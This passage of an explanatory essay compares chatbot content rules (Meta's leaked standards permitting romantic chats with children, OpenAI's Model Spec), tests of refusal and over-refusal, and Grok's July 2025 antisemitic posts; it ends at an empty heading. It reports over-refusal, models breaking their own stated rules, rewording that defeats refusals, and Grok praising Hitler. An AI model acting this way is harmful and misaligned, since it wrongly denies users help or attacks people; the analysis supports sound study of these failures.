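Students who need to see a racist argument before they can answer it do not need Meta's exception, because OpenAI's exception for critical discussion already lets a model set out the argument and explain what is wrong with it. In the reported example, Meta's user asked for the argument alone. Meta did not comment on this passage to Reuters. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, said she was puzzled that the company would allow such output. She distinguished letting a user post troubling content from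 producing it oneself. Meta's long experience of moderating other people's posts may have encouraged its staff to treat the two alike, though the report does not establish this.

The passages about children caused the greatest outcry. Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child's body as attractive. One example they listed as acceptable was an admiring remark to a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards forbade describing a child under 13 in terms that suggested sexual desirability, but as Reuters reported it, that limit did not mention teenagers.

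OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors would rule out much of this, but it is mainly about what the text depicts, while Meta's passages were about how a chatbot should talk to a child who is using it. A flirtatious message to a 15-year-old may not depict a sexual act, which is one reason a provider needs rules for young users as well as rules about content.

Elsewhere in the guidelines, Meta's staff had drawn fine distinctions. A chatbot could write an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the claim was untrue. Of three requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, the chatbot was to reject two outright and could deflect the other with a picture of Swift holding an enormous fish. Images of violence could show an elderly person being punched or kicked, but not death or gore.

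Meta's guidelines allowed a chatbot to write a false story about a real person if the story carried a disclaimer, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec would not allow a recruitment pamphlet even with one. This is partly because the subjects differ, since a disclaimer at least corrects the false belief that the story might create. It does less about the humiliation of the person in the story, and it doesn't stop someone from copying the text without the disclaimer.

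### Meta's response

After Reuters sent questions, Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta's policies banned both content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

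The passages are unlikely to be a simple mistake, because somebody wrote worked examples and chose an age for the limit, and four groups or officials at Meta approved the result. Perhaps no senior reviewer read all 200 pages closely, but in that case the chief ethicist's approval meant very little, and Meta's staff and contractors were still supposed to follow the document.

Senator Edward Markey made a related criticism in his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*. He wrote that Meta supposedly kept children off its platforms, yet its standards repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to them. He also objected that Meta had not revised the guidelines until the Reuters report made them public. Meta says it removed the material slightly earlier, before the article appeared but only after Reuters had seen the guidelines and asked about them.

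Much less is known about what replaced the old rules. Stone said that Meta was revising the document but had not changed other passages that Reuters had flagged. The company declined to provide the updated version, so the public had only Stone's description of its policies on romance with children. Meta offered no new rule on demeaning statements. Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-safety group Heat Initiative, demanded that Meta release the new guidelines so that parents could read them, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*.

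### Whether lists of protected groups are arbitrary

Any list of protected characteristics must leave some traits out, and people with those traits may reasonably ask why. Parents can struggle to find a home, and being turned away because of a child can hurt them more than losing one flat-share hurts a white applicant with many other options. US housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups, though it may not apply to someone choosing a flatmate. OpenAI could have included parents in its list.

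The 2025 rule also leaves its list open-ended by naming five traits and then adding "etc." A model has to decide whether age, caste or nationality belongs there too, which makes the rule's scope less clear than a complete list would.

There are two good replies. One is that people outside the list, such as the colleague who types slowly, still have some protection, because the model should not abuse anyone unprompted. The list mainly determines whether a user can turn that protection off, which is a smaller question than whether parents or short people deserve respect.

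The other reply is that the traits on the list have a history. Adverts that exclude white people and adverts that exclude Black people both sort applicants by race, which landlords have used to keep whole populations out of decent housing. A "no parents" rule more often reflects a wish for a quiet flat. Hellman would say that the exclusions have different social meanings. But her argument fits an advert that excludes Black people much better than it fits OpenAI's own example, because excluding white people lacks that history. OpenAI's choice to protect everyone's race is easier to defend on practical grounds.

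These replies justify having a list, but they do not show that OpenAI's list is the right one. Because the list is public, people can at least argue that parents should be on it, and OpenAI can change the advert example if the argument succeeds.

### Rules and judgment

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, relies more on judgment. It publishes what it calls a constitution and trains Claude on the principles in it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's October 2026 revision widened the difference. OpenAI had removed sections that told its model to love humanity and to be curious. It classed them as style guidance, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake.

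OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI mostly means judgment about what people want, and it is more wary of letting a model act on its own view of what is good. A passage of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose.

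The main argument for judgment is that rules miss context, because nobody who writes them will think of every setting in which a joke might appear. With the taunts about height, a model that followed the wording of the abuse rule would do worse than one that simply recognised bullying. Meta's standards are a more serious example. They were detailed and concrete, yet a contractor who applied them faithfully would have approved a chatbot flirting with a child, which most adults would have objected to without any rulebook.

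OpenAI replies first that a model can see little of the context. Rules also lead a model to answer similar requests in similar ways, so users can predict its answers. The company also argues that intelligence does not settle questions of value. A more capable model may be better at mathematics because there is a right answer to find, but people disagree about how offensive a joke may be, and greater capability cannot reveal a correct answer. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, OpenAI says, people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself.

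This is a persuasive argument for public debate but a less persuasive one against judgment, because OpenAI's rules depend on judgment too. Somebody has to decide whether abuse is "gratuitous" or whether a quotation is "properly contextualized". OpenAI acknowledges this when it compares its approach to a constitution supplemented by case law. General principles cannot anticipate every dispute, so a legal system also needs rulings on particular cases. The worked examples serve as rulings, and the flat-share advert shows how an example can extend a general rule to something its wording left out.

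Judgment is also hard to audit. A tester can check whether a model wrote "no white people" into an advert and report a violation without consulting OpenAI. But if the standard is good character, a company can defend almost any single reply as a reasonable decision in a difficult situation. Testers may also disagree with each other, as Majumdar and colleagues' two models did about rudeness.

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of scenarios meant to test models against as many statements in its Model Spec as possible. It reported broad improvement over time, but noted that part of the gain came from judging older models by newer rules. Outsiders can run such tests too, and *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between published specifications and models' behaviour.

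Someone who prefers judgment can answer that an audit measures only what the rule mentions. A model could pass every test on protected characteristics and still help the pupil mock a schoolmate's height. Testers can also assess judgment by giving a model many hard cases and asking a varied panel whether they would defend its replies. This takes more work than checking for a forbidden phrase, and the result depends on who sits on the panel, but it can catch failures that the rule's writers did not foresee.

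The argument for firm rules on offensive content is strongest where exceptions are rare and a mistake would be serious, as with sexual content involving children. It is weaker for insults between friends, where whether a joke is acceptable depends almost entirely on consent and tone. OpenAI's levels already reflect much of this difference, since they fix the ban on sexual content involving minors but let users choose to be roasted. Hateful content falls between these cases. A fixed rule suits requests for slurs or propaganda, but a novelist writing a racist sheriff needs a model that can tell depiction from endorsement.

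### Published and secret standards

When a chatbot flirts with a child, the conversation alone doesn't show whether it malfunctioned or did what its makers allowed. The Reuters report mattered because it showed that Meta's written standards permitted the behaviour, which changed the complaint from a fault in the software to a decision by the company.

OpenAI, too, says it publishes its rules to help people tell whether unwelcome behaviour is a mistake or intended, and so whether to ask for a fix or a different rule. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* adds that publication can benefit the company. Users, regulators and courts may care what OpenAI intended as well as what its chatbot said, and a published standard is evidence of that intention. By the same reasoning, a company whose written rules show bad intentions has good reason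 to keep them private.

Companies also have more respectable reasons for secrecy. Detailed examples of borderline content can be unpleasant out of context, and they may help people get around a limit. The software developer Simon Willison finds Meta's confidentiality understandable. But in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, he also calls such documents some of the best available evidence of how a chatbot can be expected to behave, and wants AI companies to be more open about them. A company could address most of the concern by publishing its rules and some examples while withholding details that would help someone evade a safeguard.

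The comparison between OpenAI and Meta is slightly unfair to Meta, because OpenAI wrote the Model Spec for the public, knowing that journalists would read it, while Meta's standards were working instructions for the people who trained its models. OpenAI says that the Model Spec does not contain every internal policy distinction, so it presumably has more detailed, unpublished material. But it promises that the public text is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. If a leak revealed an OpenAI instruction to approve demeaning paragraphs about Black people, OpenAI would have broken that promise. Meta had made no comparable promise about its standards.

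A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that even a complete public rulebook is of little use unless a company commits to keeping it complete, because the company could otherwise switch to a secret version the next year without telling anyone. The reader also wants companies to disclose the rules for models that they use only internally, which might be more powerful than the ones they sell.

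In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI committed to telling people about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, and to disclosing more when it changes that behaviour significantly, for instance to comply with local law. If a country's law requires a model to omit information that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model must state in each affected reply what kind of information is missing and why. The commitment to disclose important rules applies only to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers to do the same but does not require it, so people who use another business's app may not be able to find out which extra limits that business has set.

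## Tests of what chatbots refuse and what they let through

To find out whether a chatbot follows its content standard, testers send it many requests and count two kinds of error. Harmful compliance means producing content the standard forbids, and over-refusal means declining a request the standard allows. Testers need both counts because a chatbot that refused every request would make no errors of the first kind but would be useless.

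### How testers turn a rule into a score

To test a chatbot against OpenAI's 2025 rule on hateful content, a tester first writes both permitted and forbidden requests, such as OpenAI's two flat-share adverts. The tester then chooses a system prompt and sends the model each request in a fresh conversation, often several times because its answers may vary. A person or another model labels the replies. The harmful compliance rate is the share of forbidden requests that the model fulfils, and the over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that it declines.

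Tests need more labels than "refused" and "complied", because a chatbot asked for a "no white people" advert may write the advert but leave out the exclusion, which is partly a refusal and partly a helpful answer.

Researchers often use software to label replies as refusals or compliance. For *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) used a program that searched replies for 48 phrases such as "I cannot". It counted very short replies as refusals, and substantial replies without any of the phrases as compliance. If a long reply contained a refusal phrase, an AI judge read the whole exchange. The judge can catch a chatbot that condemns an extremist pamphlet and then writes it anyway. But a substantial reply that changes the subject without using a listed phrase would count as compliance.

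Early tests looked only at harmful output. In 2020 Samuel Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. Models completed the sentences, and an automated classifier scored the results for toxicity. Even innocuous openings sometimes led to abuse. Those models just continued text, so refusing harmless requests became a problem only when companies trained chatbots to decline some requests. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

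### Why most refusals can be mistakes

When hateful requests are rare, most of a chatbot's refusals can be wrong even if its filter has low error rates. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are hateful, and its filter catches 98% of the hateful ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. The chatbot would correctly refuse 980 requests and wrongly refuse 19,980.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
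|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful requests | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Other requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,960 | 979,040 | 1,000,000 |

About 95% of the filter's refusals are mistakes. A test with 500 hateful and 500 harmless prompts would not show this, because the filter would correctly refuse 490 prompts and wrongly refuse only 10.

Catching the last 20 hateful requests would barely change the proportion of refusals that are correct. For half of them to be correct, the filter would have to cut its wrong refusals from 2% to about 0.1% of harmless requests. A second filter could help by rechecking everything the first one stopped. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 960 correct refusals and 400 wrong ones would remain, and 40 hateful requests would get through in total. But filters trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the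 real improvement would probably be smaller.

Whether stopping one hateful reply justifies 20 wrong refusals depends on the content. Most people would accept that ratio for sexual material involving children, but it is much harder to justify for a tasteless joke that one adult would have read in private.

### Models that break the rules they describe

Mittal, who works at Microsoft, asked four models to describe their own safety rules and then checked whether the models followed them. All four models were more than a year old by December 2026. Mittal asked five questions about each of 45 categories of harm, covering when the model would refuse, when it would comply, and whether a fictional or professional setting made a difference. A judge model classified each answer as an absolute refusal, a refusal with stated exceptions, a rule that also varied with framing, or too vague to test.

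In separate conversations, each model received 450 plainly harmful requests, 9,000 rewordings of them, XSTest, and OR-Bench, a set of seemingly toxic prompts. This gave 47,496 observations in all.

| Model | Categories where it claimed always to refuse | Harmful requests refused as first written | Reworded requests refused | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 67% | 23% | 0.55 |
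| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 66% | 14% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 45 | 56% | 19% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 94% | 75% | 0.80 |

The consistency score is the share of testable replies that matched the model's stated rule, averaged over the categories. DeepSeek's model stated that it would refuse all requests in a category about religious proselytising, but it complied with them and scored zero. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five categories. OpenAI's o4-mini, which works through a problem before answering, followed its stated rules most often, but its rules were too vague to test in 13 categories.

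The score is less informative than it looks, because a model that refused everything would have appeared perfectly consistent. Mittal predicted a refusal on the harmful requests under every kind of stated rule, and all 14,072 violations came from those requests. o4-mini came close to refusing everything. It refused every OR-Bench prompt and 76% of XSTest, although only 44% of the XSTest prompts are unsafe. If all its XSTest replies were valid, it must have refused at least 142 of the 250 safe prompts. These refusal figures may be too high, since any reply under 30 characters counted as a refusal.

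Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and described it as external to the four models under test, but it was one of them.

GPT-4.1 refused two-thirds of the harmful requests as first written but less than a quarter after rewording. This drop doesn't depend on the stated rules, and it is the more worrying result. A test that uses only the original wording would make such a model look much stricter than it is.

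The mismatch between what a chatbot says and what it does is mainly a reason not to trust its account of its own limits. A model can produce a firm-sounding policy that nobody at the company wrote. Whether GPT-4.1 follows a rule it has just described therefore doesn't show whether it complies with OpenAI's Model Spec.

### Refusals that change without an announcement

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which repeats the same requests biweekly to show when a company changes its limits. They chose 421 topics, 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from work on censorship in China. They collected 3,121 passages from related Wikipedia pages, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat them, and ran them through OpenAI's separate moderation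 filter.

Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a refusal is more likely due to the subject than to rude wording. The user has also supplied the text, and OpenAI's exception for such text would seem to cover repeating it. Nearly all refusals by OpenAI's models in this test therefore look like over-refusals.

Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the system. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. DeepSeek has to follow Chinese rules on political content, and its model often refused topics that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's systems did not.

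Some changes came without any announcement. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel. In early September GPT-5 started refusing material about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills. Dai and colleagues note the timing but do not claim that the bill caused the change. OpenAI could have retrained the model or adjusted a filter for an unrelated reason.

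People rarely ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia, so the test is a poor measure of how often GPT-5 declines an ordinary question about abortion. It is better at detecting changes over time, because the requests stay the same. It also shows how an average can mislead, since a system that refuses 1% of all requests may refuse a large share of those about one subject.

Earlier audits that Dai and colleagues cite found that moderation systems were more likely to mistakenly flag text about people's identities. The 19,980 wrong refusals in the invented example would probably also affect people asking about antisemitism or gay history more often than people asking for a soup recipe.

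### Disagreement over what is offensive

All these rates depend on someone deciding which content is offensive, and people often disagree. In 2017 Thomas Davidson and colleagues published a set of about 25,000 tweets. At least three paid labellers had classed each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. A majority chose hate speech for 5% of the tweets, but the labellers chose it unanimously for only 1.3%, so roughly three-quarters of the tweets in the hate-speech category had at least one dissenter.

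The disagreement depends partly on who the labellers are. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. They were also more likely to see toxicity in posts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In an earlier experiment, labellers rated fewer tweets in that dialect as offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

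A tester who takes a majority vote discards the minority's objections. If two labellers out of three see nothing wrong with a joke about Muslims, the joke passes, even if the third, who objects, is the only Muslim among them. But if one objection is enough to fail a joke, the tester will reject too many, since almost every joke about religion offends somebody.

Testers can easily confuse whether a reply offends people with whether it breaks a written rule. When they measure offence, disagreement is part of the answer, and they should report how many people objected and who they were. When they check a reply against a rule, a labeller who disagrees may have misread the rule, and an expert can correct the mistake. But even careful experts sometimes differ over a word like "gratuitous". When they do, a gap of one or two percentage points between chatbots may reflect only the choice of labellers.

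Companies increasingly use language models to grade chatbot replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Sensitive Conversations* states that the company does this in its tests of disallowed content. A model can grade thousands of replies quickly, but it may apply a different standard of offensiveness from the written one.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested two small open models on 500 of Davidson's tweets, of which 150 were hateful, 200 offensive and 150 neither. With no policy to apply, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B marked 74.6% of the tweets for removal. Mistral-7B marked 82.8%, which must have included at least 64 of the 150 tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive.

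The researchers then gave each model either a looser policy, which removed only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics, or a stricter one, which removed slurs and other offensive language regardless of intent. Barreto and colleagues report that the models kept their first decision in 27% to 52% of the cases where the new policy conflicted with it.

Those percentages probably overstate how often the models kept to their own standard instead of the policy, because the count of conflicts appears to include every tweet a model had first removed, and the most hateful of those would still be removed under the looser policy. Mistral-7B kept about 110 removals under that policy, and the sample had 150 hateful tweets, so it may have applied the policy quite well. Llama kept about 183, including at least 33 that Davidson's labellers did not consider hateful. The evidence that a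 model keeps to its own standard is therefore fairly good for Llama and weak for Mistral-7B. Larger models may follow a policy more closely, but a company that uses one as a grader should check its decisions against those of people who know the rule.

### What companies report about their own models

Companies publish safety results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, reports how often replies to deliberately difficult prompts did not break the company's rules. Sol and Luna are two versions of GPT-5.6.

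| Content | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Sexual | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.9% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |

OpenAI built the test from real conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well, and it switched off the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. For example, Sol's sexual-content score was lower than its predecessor's, but OpenAI uses an additional safeguard to stop graphic erotica from reaching users.

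The hate scores also appear to come from a very small test. They match the scores Sol and Luna would get on 57 prompts if Sol failed once and Luna twice. One failure in 57 prompts would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% on similar prompts. OpenAI considers the differences between Sol and its predecessor statistically insignificant except on gore and sexual content.

The August results do not include a score for harassment. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gave 65.3% for threatening harassment in the August version of GPT-5 and 70.6% after an update. Scores for non-violent hate rose from 80.0% to 85.3%, and those for exploitative sexual content from 78.5% to 91.0%. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because its prompts, graders and policies change between them, so the difference between 85.3% and Sol's 98.2% is not good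 evidence that hateful output has nearly disappeared.

Even a comparison within one card can make a new model look better than it is. If a company selects prompts that its old model handled badly, the new model may do better on those prompts while making new mistakes on others. The improvements may still be real, but a fresh set of prompts would be a fairer test.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra, the company's next major model, matched or exceeded GPT-5.6 Sol on the difficult prompts. OpenAI also measured over-refusal and found that Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental warnings. Improvement on both measures is better evidence than improvement on only one, because a company can always reduce harmful compliance by making a model refuse more.

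Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests on harmful and benign requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages. With no system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones. The instructions therefore cut harmful responses by more than 90% but caused a small number of wrong refusals.

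At those claude.ai rates, the model in the invented example would correctly handle about 995 hateful requests and wrongly refuse 3,400 benign ones. If it handled the hateful requests by refusing them, about 77% of its refusals would be mistakes, even though it is far more accurate than the imaginary filter. The real proportion would probably be lower, because Anthropic's benign prompts were about sensitive subjects and most everyday requests are not.

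Anthropic's overall rate is weak evidence about offensive content, because most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the company's previous release, Claude Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs. More relevant evidence came from policy experts who read transcripts of longer conversations for Anthropic. They found Fable 5.1 slightly more willing than Claude Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user described the request as an academic or historical exercise. Such a response could be a failure or a useful history lesson, depending on what the extremist character said.

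In *GPT-5.6*, which discusses an earlier system card for the same OpenAI models, Mowshowitz argued that it is no great concern if a determined user can extract some hateful statements, provided such output is rare in practice. He preferred OpenAI's figures from real traffic to results on adversarial prompts. This view is reasonable for private chats but less convincing for a chatbot that posts in public, because Tay's worst users also had to ask it for offensive posts.

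A company is well placed to run these tests because it can use real conversations and compare versions of a model before release. It can also publish unfavorable results, as OpenAI did about gore and sexual content. But the score measures agreement with the company's own policy. If Meta had tested a chatbot against its leaked standards, the paragraph about Black people's intelligence that those standards allowed would have passed.

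### Prejudice without an offensive word

A chatbot can also pass every test of offensive language and still discriminate, as Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024. They gave language models pairs of short texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner expressed the same thought with "I am".

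Researchers gave language models texts in African American English, asked what the writer was like, and measured which adjectives the models gave the highest probability. These included "lazy" and "stupid". The associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments with people. But when the researchers asked the same models directly about Black people, the descriptions were mostly positive.

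The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial where the defendant's own words were the only evidence, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% of cases when those words were in African American English and 22.8% when they were in standard English. The stereotypes were weaker for Appalachian and Indian English, which suggests that the models weren't just reacting to informal or non-standard writing.

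Hofmann and colleagues tested older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current chatbots. They found that training on human preferences had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable without removing the prejudice against the dialect, a finding still relevant to how companies test. Raters can easily penalise a racist sentence, but they have no reason to penalise a polite job suggestion when they see only one applicant.

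A filter would miss dialect discrimination because the bias becomes visible only when a tester changes the dialect, keeps everything else the same and compares many pairs of answers. Anthropic tests its models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which describes people from different social groups and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes about them. Because the questions identify the groups openly, a model could do well on that benchmark and still recommend a worse job to someone who writes "I be so happy".

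## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and mocked people with Jewish surnames. Elon Musk controlled both X and Grok's maker, xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence, part of SpaceX). He wanted Grok to be an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, and xAI had loosened Grok's instructions a few days earlier. xAI had told Grok in writing to risk giving offence, whereas Microsoft never meant Tay to be offensive.

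### From the promised improvement to the apology

X users tag Grok's account beneath a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, and Grok replies in the same thread. Changes to its system prompt had caused problems before July, as Czopek (2025) describes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* In February, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok answered questions about baseball and taxes with remarks on a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. It also questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. xAI blamed the South African remarks on an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised to publish its prompts, which is why outsiders could read some of the July changes.

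In June, Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train it on. Some replied that covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

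| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI tells Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A software update brings outdated instructions back into use |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler; xAI starts deleting posts, removes the "politically incorrect" instruction and stops Grok's text replies |
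| 9 July | Musk says Grok was too easy to manipulate; xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 |
| 11–12 July | xAI apologises overnight |
| 15 July | xAI restores the permission to be politically incorrect |

The time of the software update comes from xAI's apology, quoted at length in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). xAI said the update ran for 16 hours, so it must have ended at about 6 p.m. New York time on 8 July, around when Grok's account first called its posts an error.

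The best-known posts concerned an account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed by floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Tufekci notes in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown* that the account was a fake set up to cause outrage. Grok attached the name to a woman in a screenshot and commented on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase. NPR found what appears to be the same video of the woman on TikTok from 2021, four years before the flood.

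When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok chose Hitler. When asked why, it described Hitler rounding people up and putting them in camps. It also called itself MechaHitler, a name from a video game, and wrote rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota politician, at other users' request. Several people pointed out the mistake about Steinberg. CBS News found that Grok admitted the mistake several times but then made more antisemitic remarks, sometimes in the same conversation.

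### What caused the posts

People first suspected the instruction about politically incorrect claims, because anyone could read it. By the morning of 8 July, users were already complaining that Grok had tilted to the right, for example by calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI attributed the shift to the new prompt. xAI deleted the instruction on 8 July. According to The Decoder, Grok wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks" had let it comment on Ashkenazi surnames, but a chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence.

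In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz doubted that this instruction was enough to cause the posts, arguing that adding the same line to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He thought further training was a more likely cause, since Musk had talked of retraining Grok. He also quoted an observer who had noticed a larger change to the prompt two days earlier, which removed warnings about relying on X posts and search results.

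xAI blamed different instructions, which it said it had already retired. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines. They told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said it had identified them through ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what changes. In its account, these lines led Grok to repeat hate speech from the same thread and to voice unethical opinions for the sake of engagement.

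This explanation fits the timing well. It also fits reports, mentioned by Mowshowitz, that the private version of Grok behaved normally, because xAI said the fault was in software that served only the public account. But xAI's statement included no figures from its experiments, and the company had an obvious interest in blaming obsolete code rather than a policy its owner had promoted. The line about offending people is also very close in spirit to the published one, and somebody at xAI must once have written it and put it into use.

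On 9 July Musk explained the posts by writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Neo-Nazi accounts did goad Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, which gives his explanation some support. Mowshowitz adds that people shared the worst examples selectively, and that messages to Grok can contain instructions that don't appear in a screenshot.

Other posts are harder to blame on users. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that Grok had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges. Nobody had posted anything bigoted earlier in that thread, and several users had objected without effect. The Decoder also reported antisemitic replies with no clear prompting. Such cases contradict Musk's account and part of xAI's, because Grok had no bigotry in the thread to mirror. They are compatible with xAI's point about engagement, because pursuing engagement could lead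 a chatbot to say outrageous things even to people who don't want to hear them.

The training data must have supplied the catchphrase and the stereotypes. Axios reported that Musk had complained in June of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he complained the day after the apology that the right "doesn't write very much" and that there was little text from the political middle. In *Chatbot Grok Doesn't Glitch*, Beacken and Becker (2025) blame Musk's own platform, arguing that Grok reflected X, where he had reinstated banned extremists and hateful posts often reached large audiences.

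Neither version explains the timing, because Grok's training data contained antisemitic text before 8 July, as did its competitors'. xAI had also just said that the underlying model was not the cause. According to Futurism, someone who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the version on X seemed to lack some of the controls that companies usually add after the first stage of training. If so, the instructions were given to a model with weaker safeguards than most, which would explain why Mowshowitz found it hard to believe that one line could have such a large effect.

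The explanations are mostly compatible, but xAI is more to blame for some of the causes than for others. Musk and xAI could not control what users typed, and every large model has learned from some vile text. But xAI changed Grok's instructions that week and could have tested them beforehand.

### Why a short instruction affects every topic

A system prompt applies to answers on any subject, which is how Grok came to mention South Africa in answers about baseball in May. An instruction can also have effects beyond its literal meaning, because a language model has learned which kinds of writing often occur together. Online, the phrase "politically incorrect" introduces racist jokes as well as unwelcome statistics, so telling a model to be politically incorrect can make both more likely. xAI's instruction required claims to be well substantiated, but the same model had to judge whether they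 were. Mowshowitz observed that Grok made claims with great confidence just because it had found a source, and the earlier change had removed warnings about treating X posts as reliable.

Cooper (2025), a journalist at The American Prospect, asked several experts why an attempt to make Grok less "woke" would produce praise of Hitler. He points to emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one kind of bad behaviour apparently leads to others. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then began praising Hitler and telling users to kill themselves. Because retraining changes a model more deeply than a new prompt does, this result supports the suspicion that further training caused Grok's posts more than the suspicion that the published prompt line did.

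A bad reply in a thread makes another more likely because the model uses the earlier text to predict what comes next. After a sneer at a surname, it predicts what someone who sneers at surnames would add. The Steinberg conversations followed this pattern. People asked what "every damn time" meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews, and someone then asked about historical figures.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the Times tested how xAI's prompts affected Grok's politics by asking it 41 political questions under prompts used at different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok did not pick either side under the 16 May prompt. With the July instruction to be politically incorrect, its answer was the left.

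By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved more than half of the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A few sentences in the prompt could therefore shift answers on many subjects within days, but not always in the intended direction. The test measured political opinions, not hateful content, so it can't show whether the published line was enough to cause the posts about Hitler.

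### Why posting in public made the harm different

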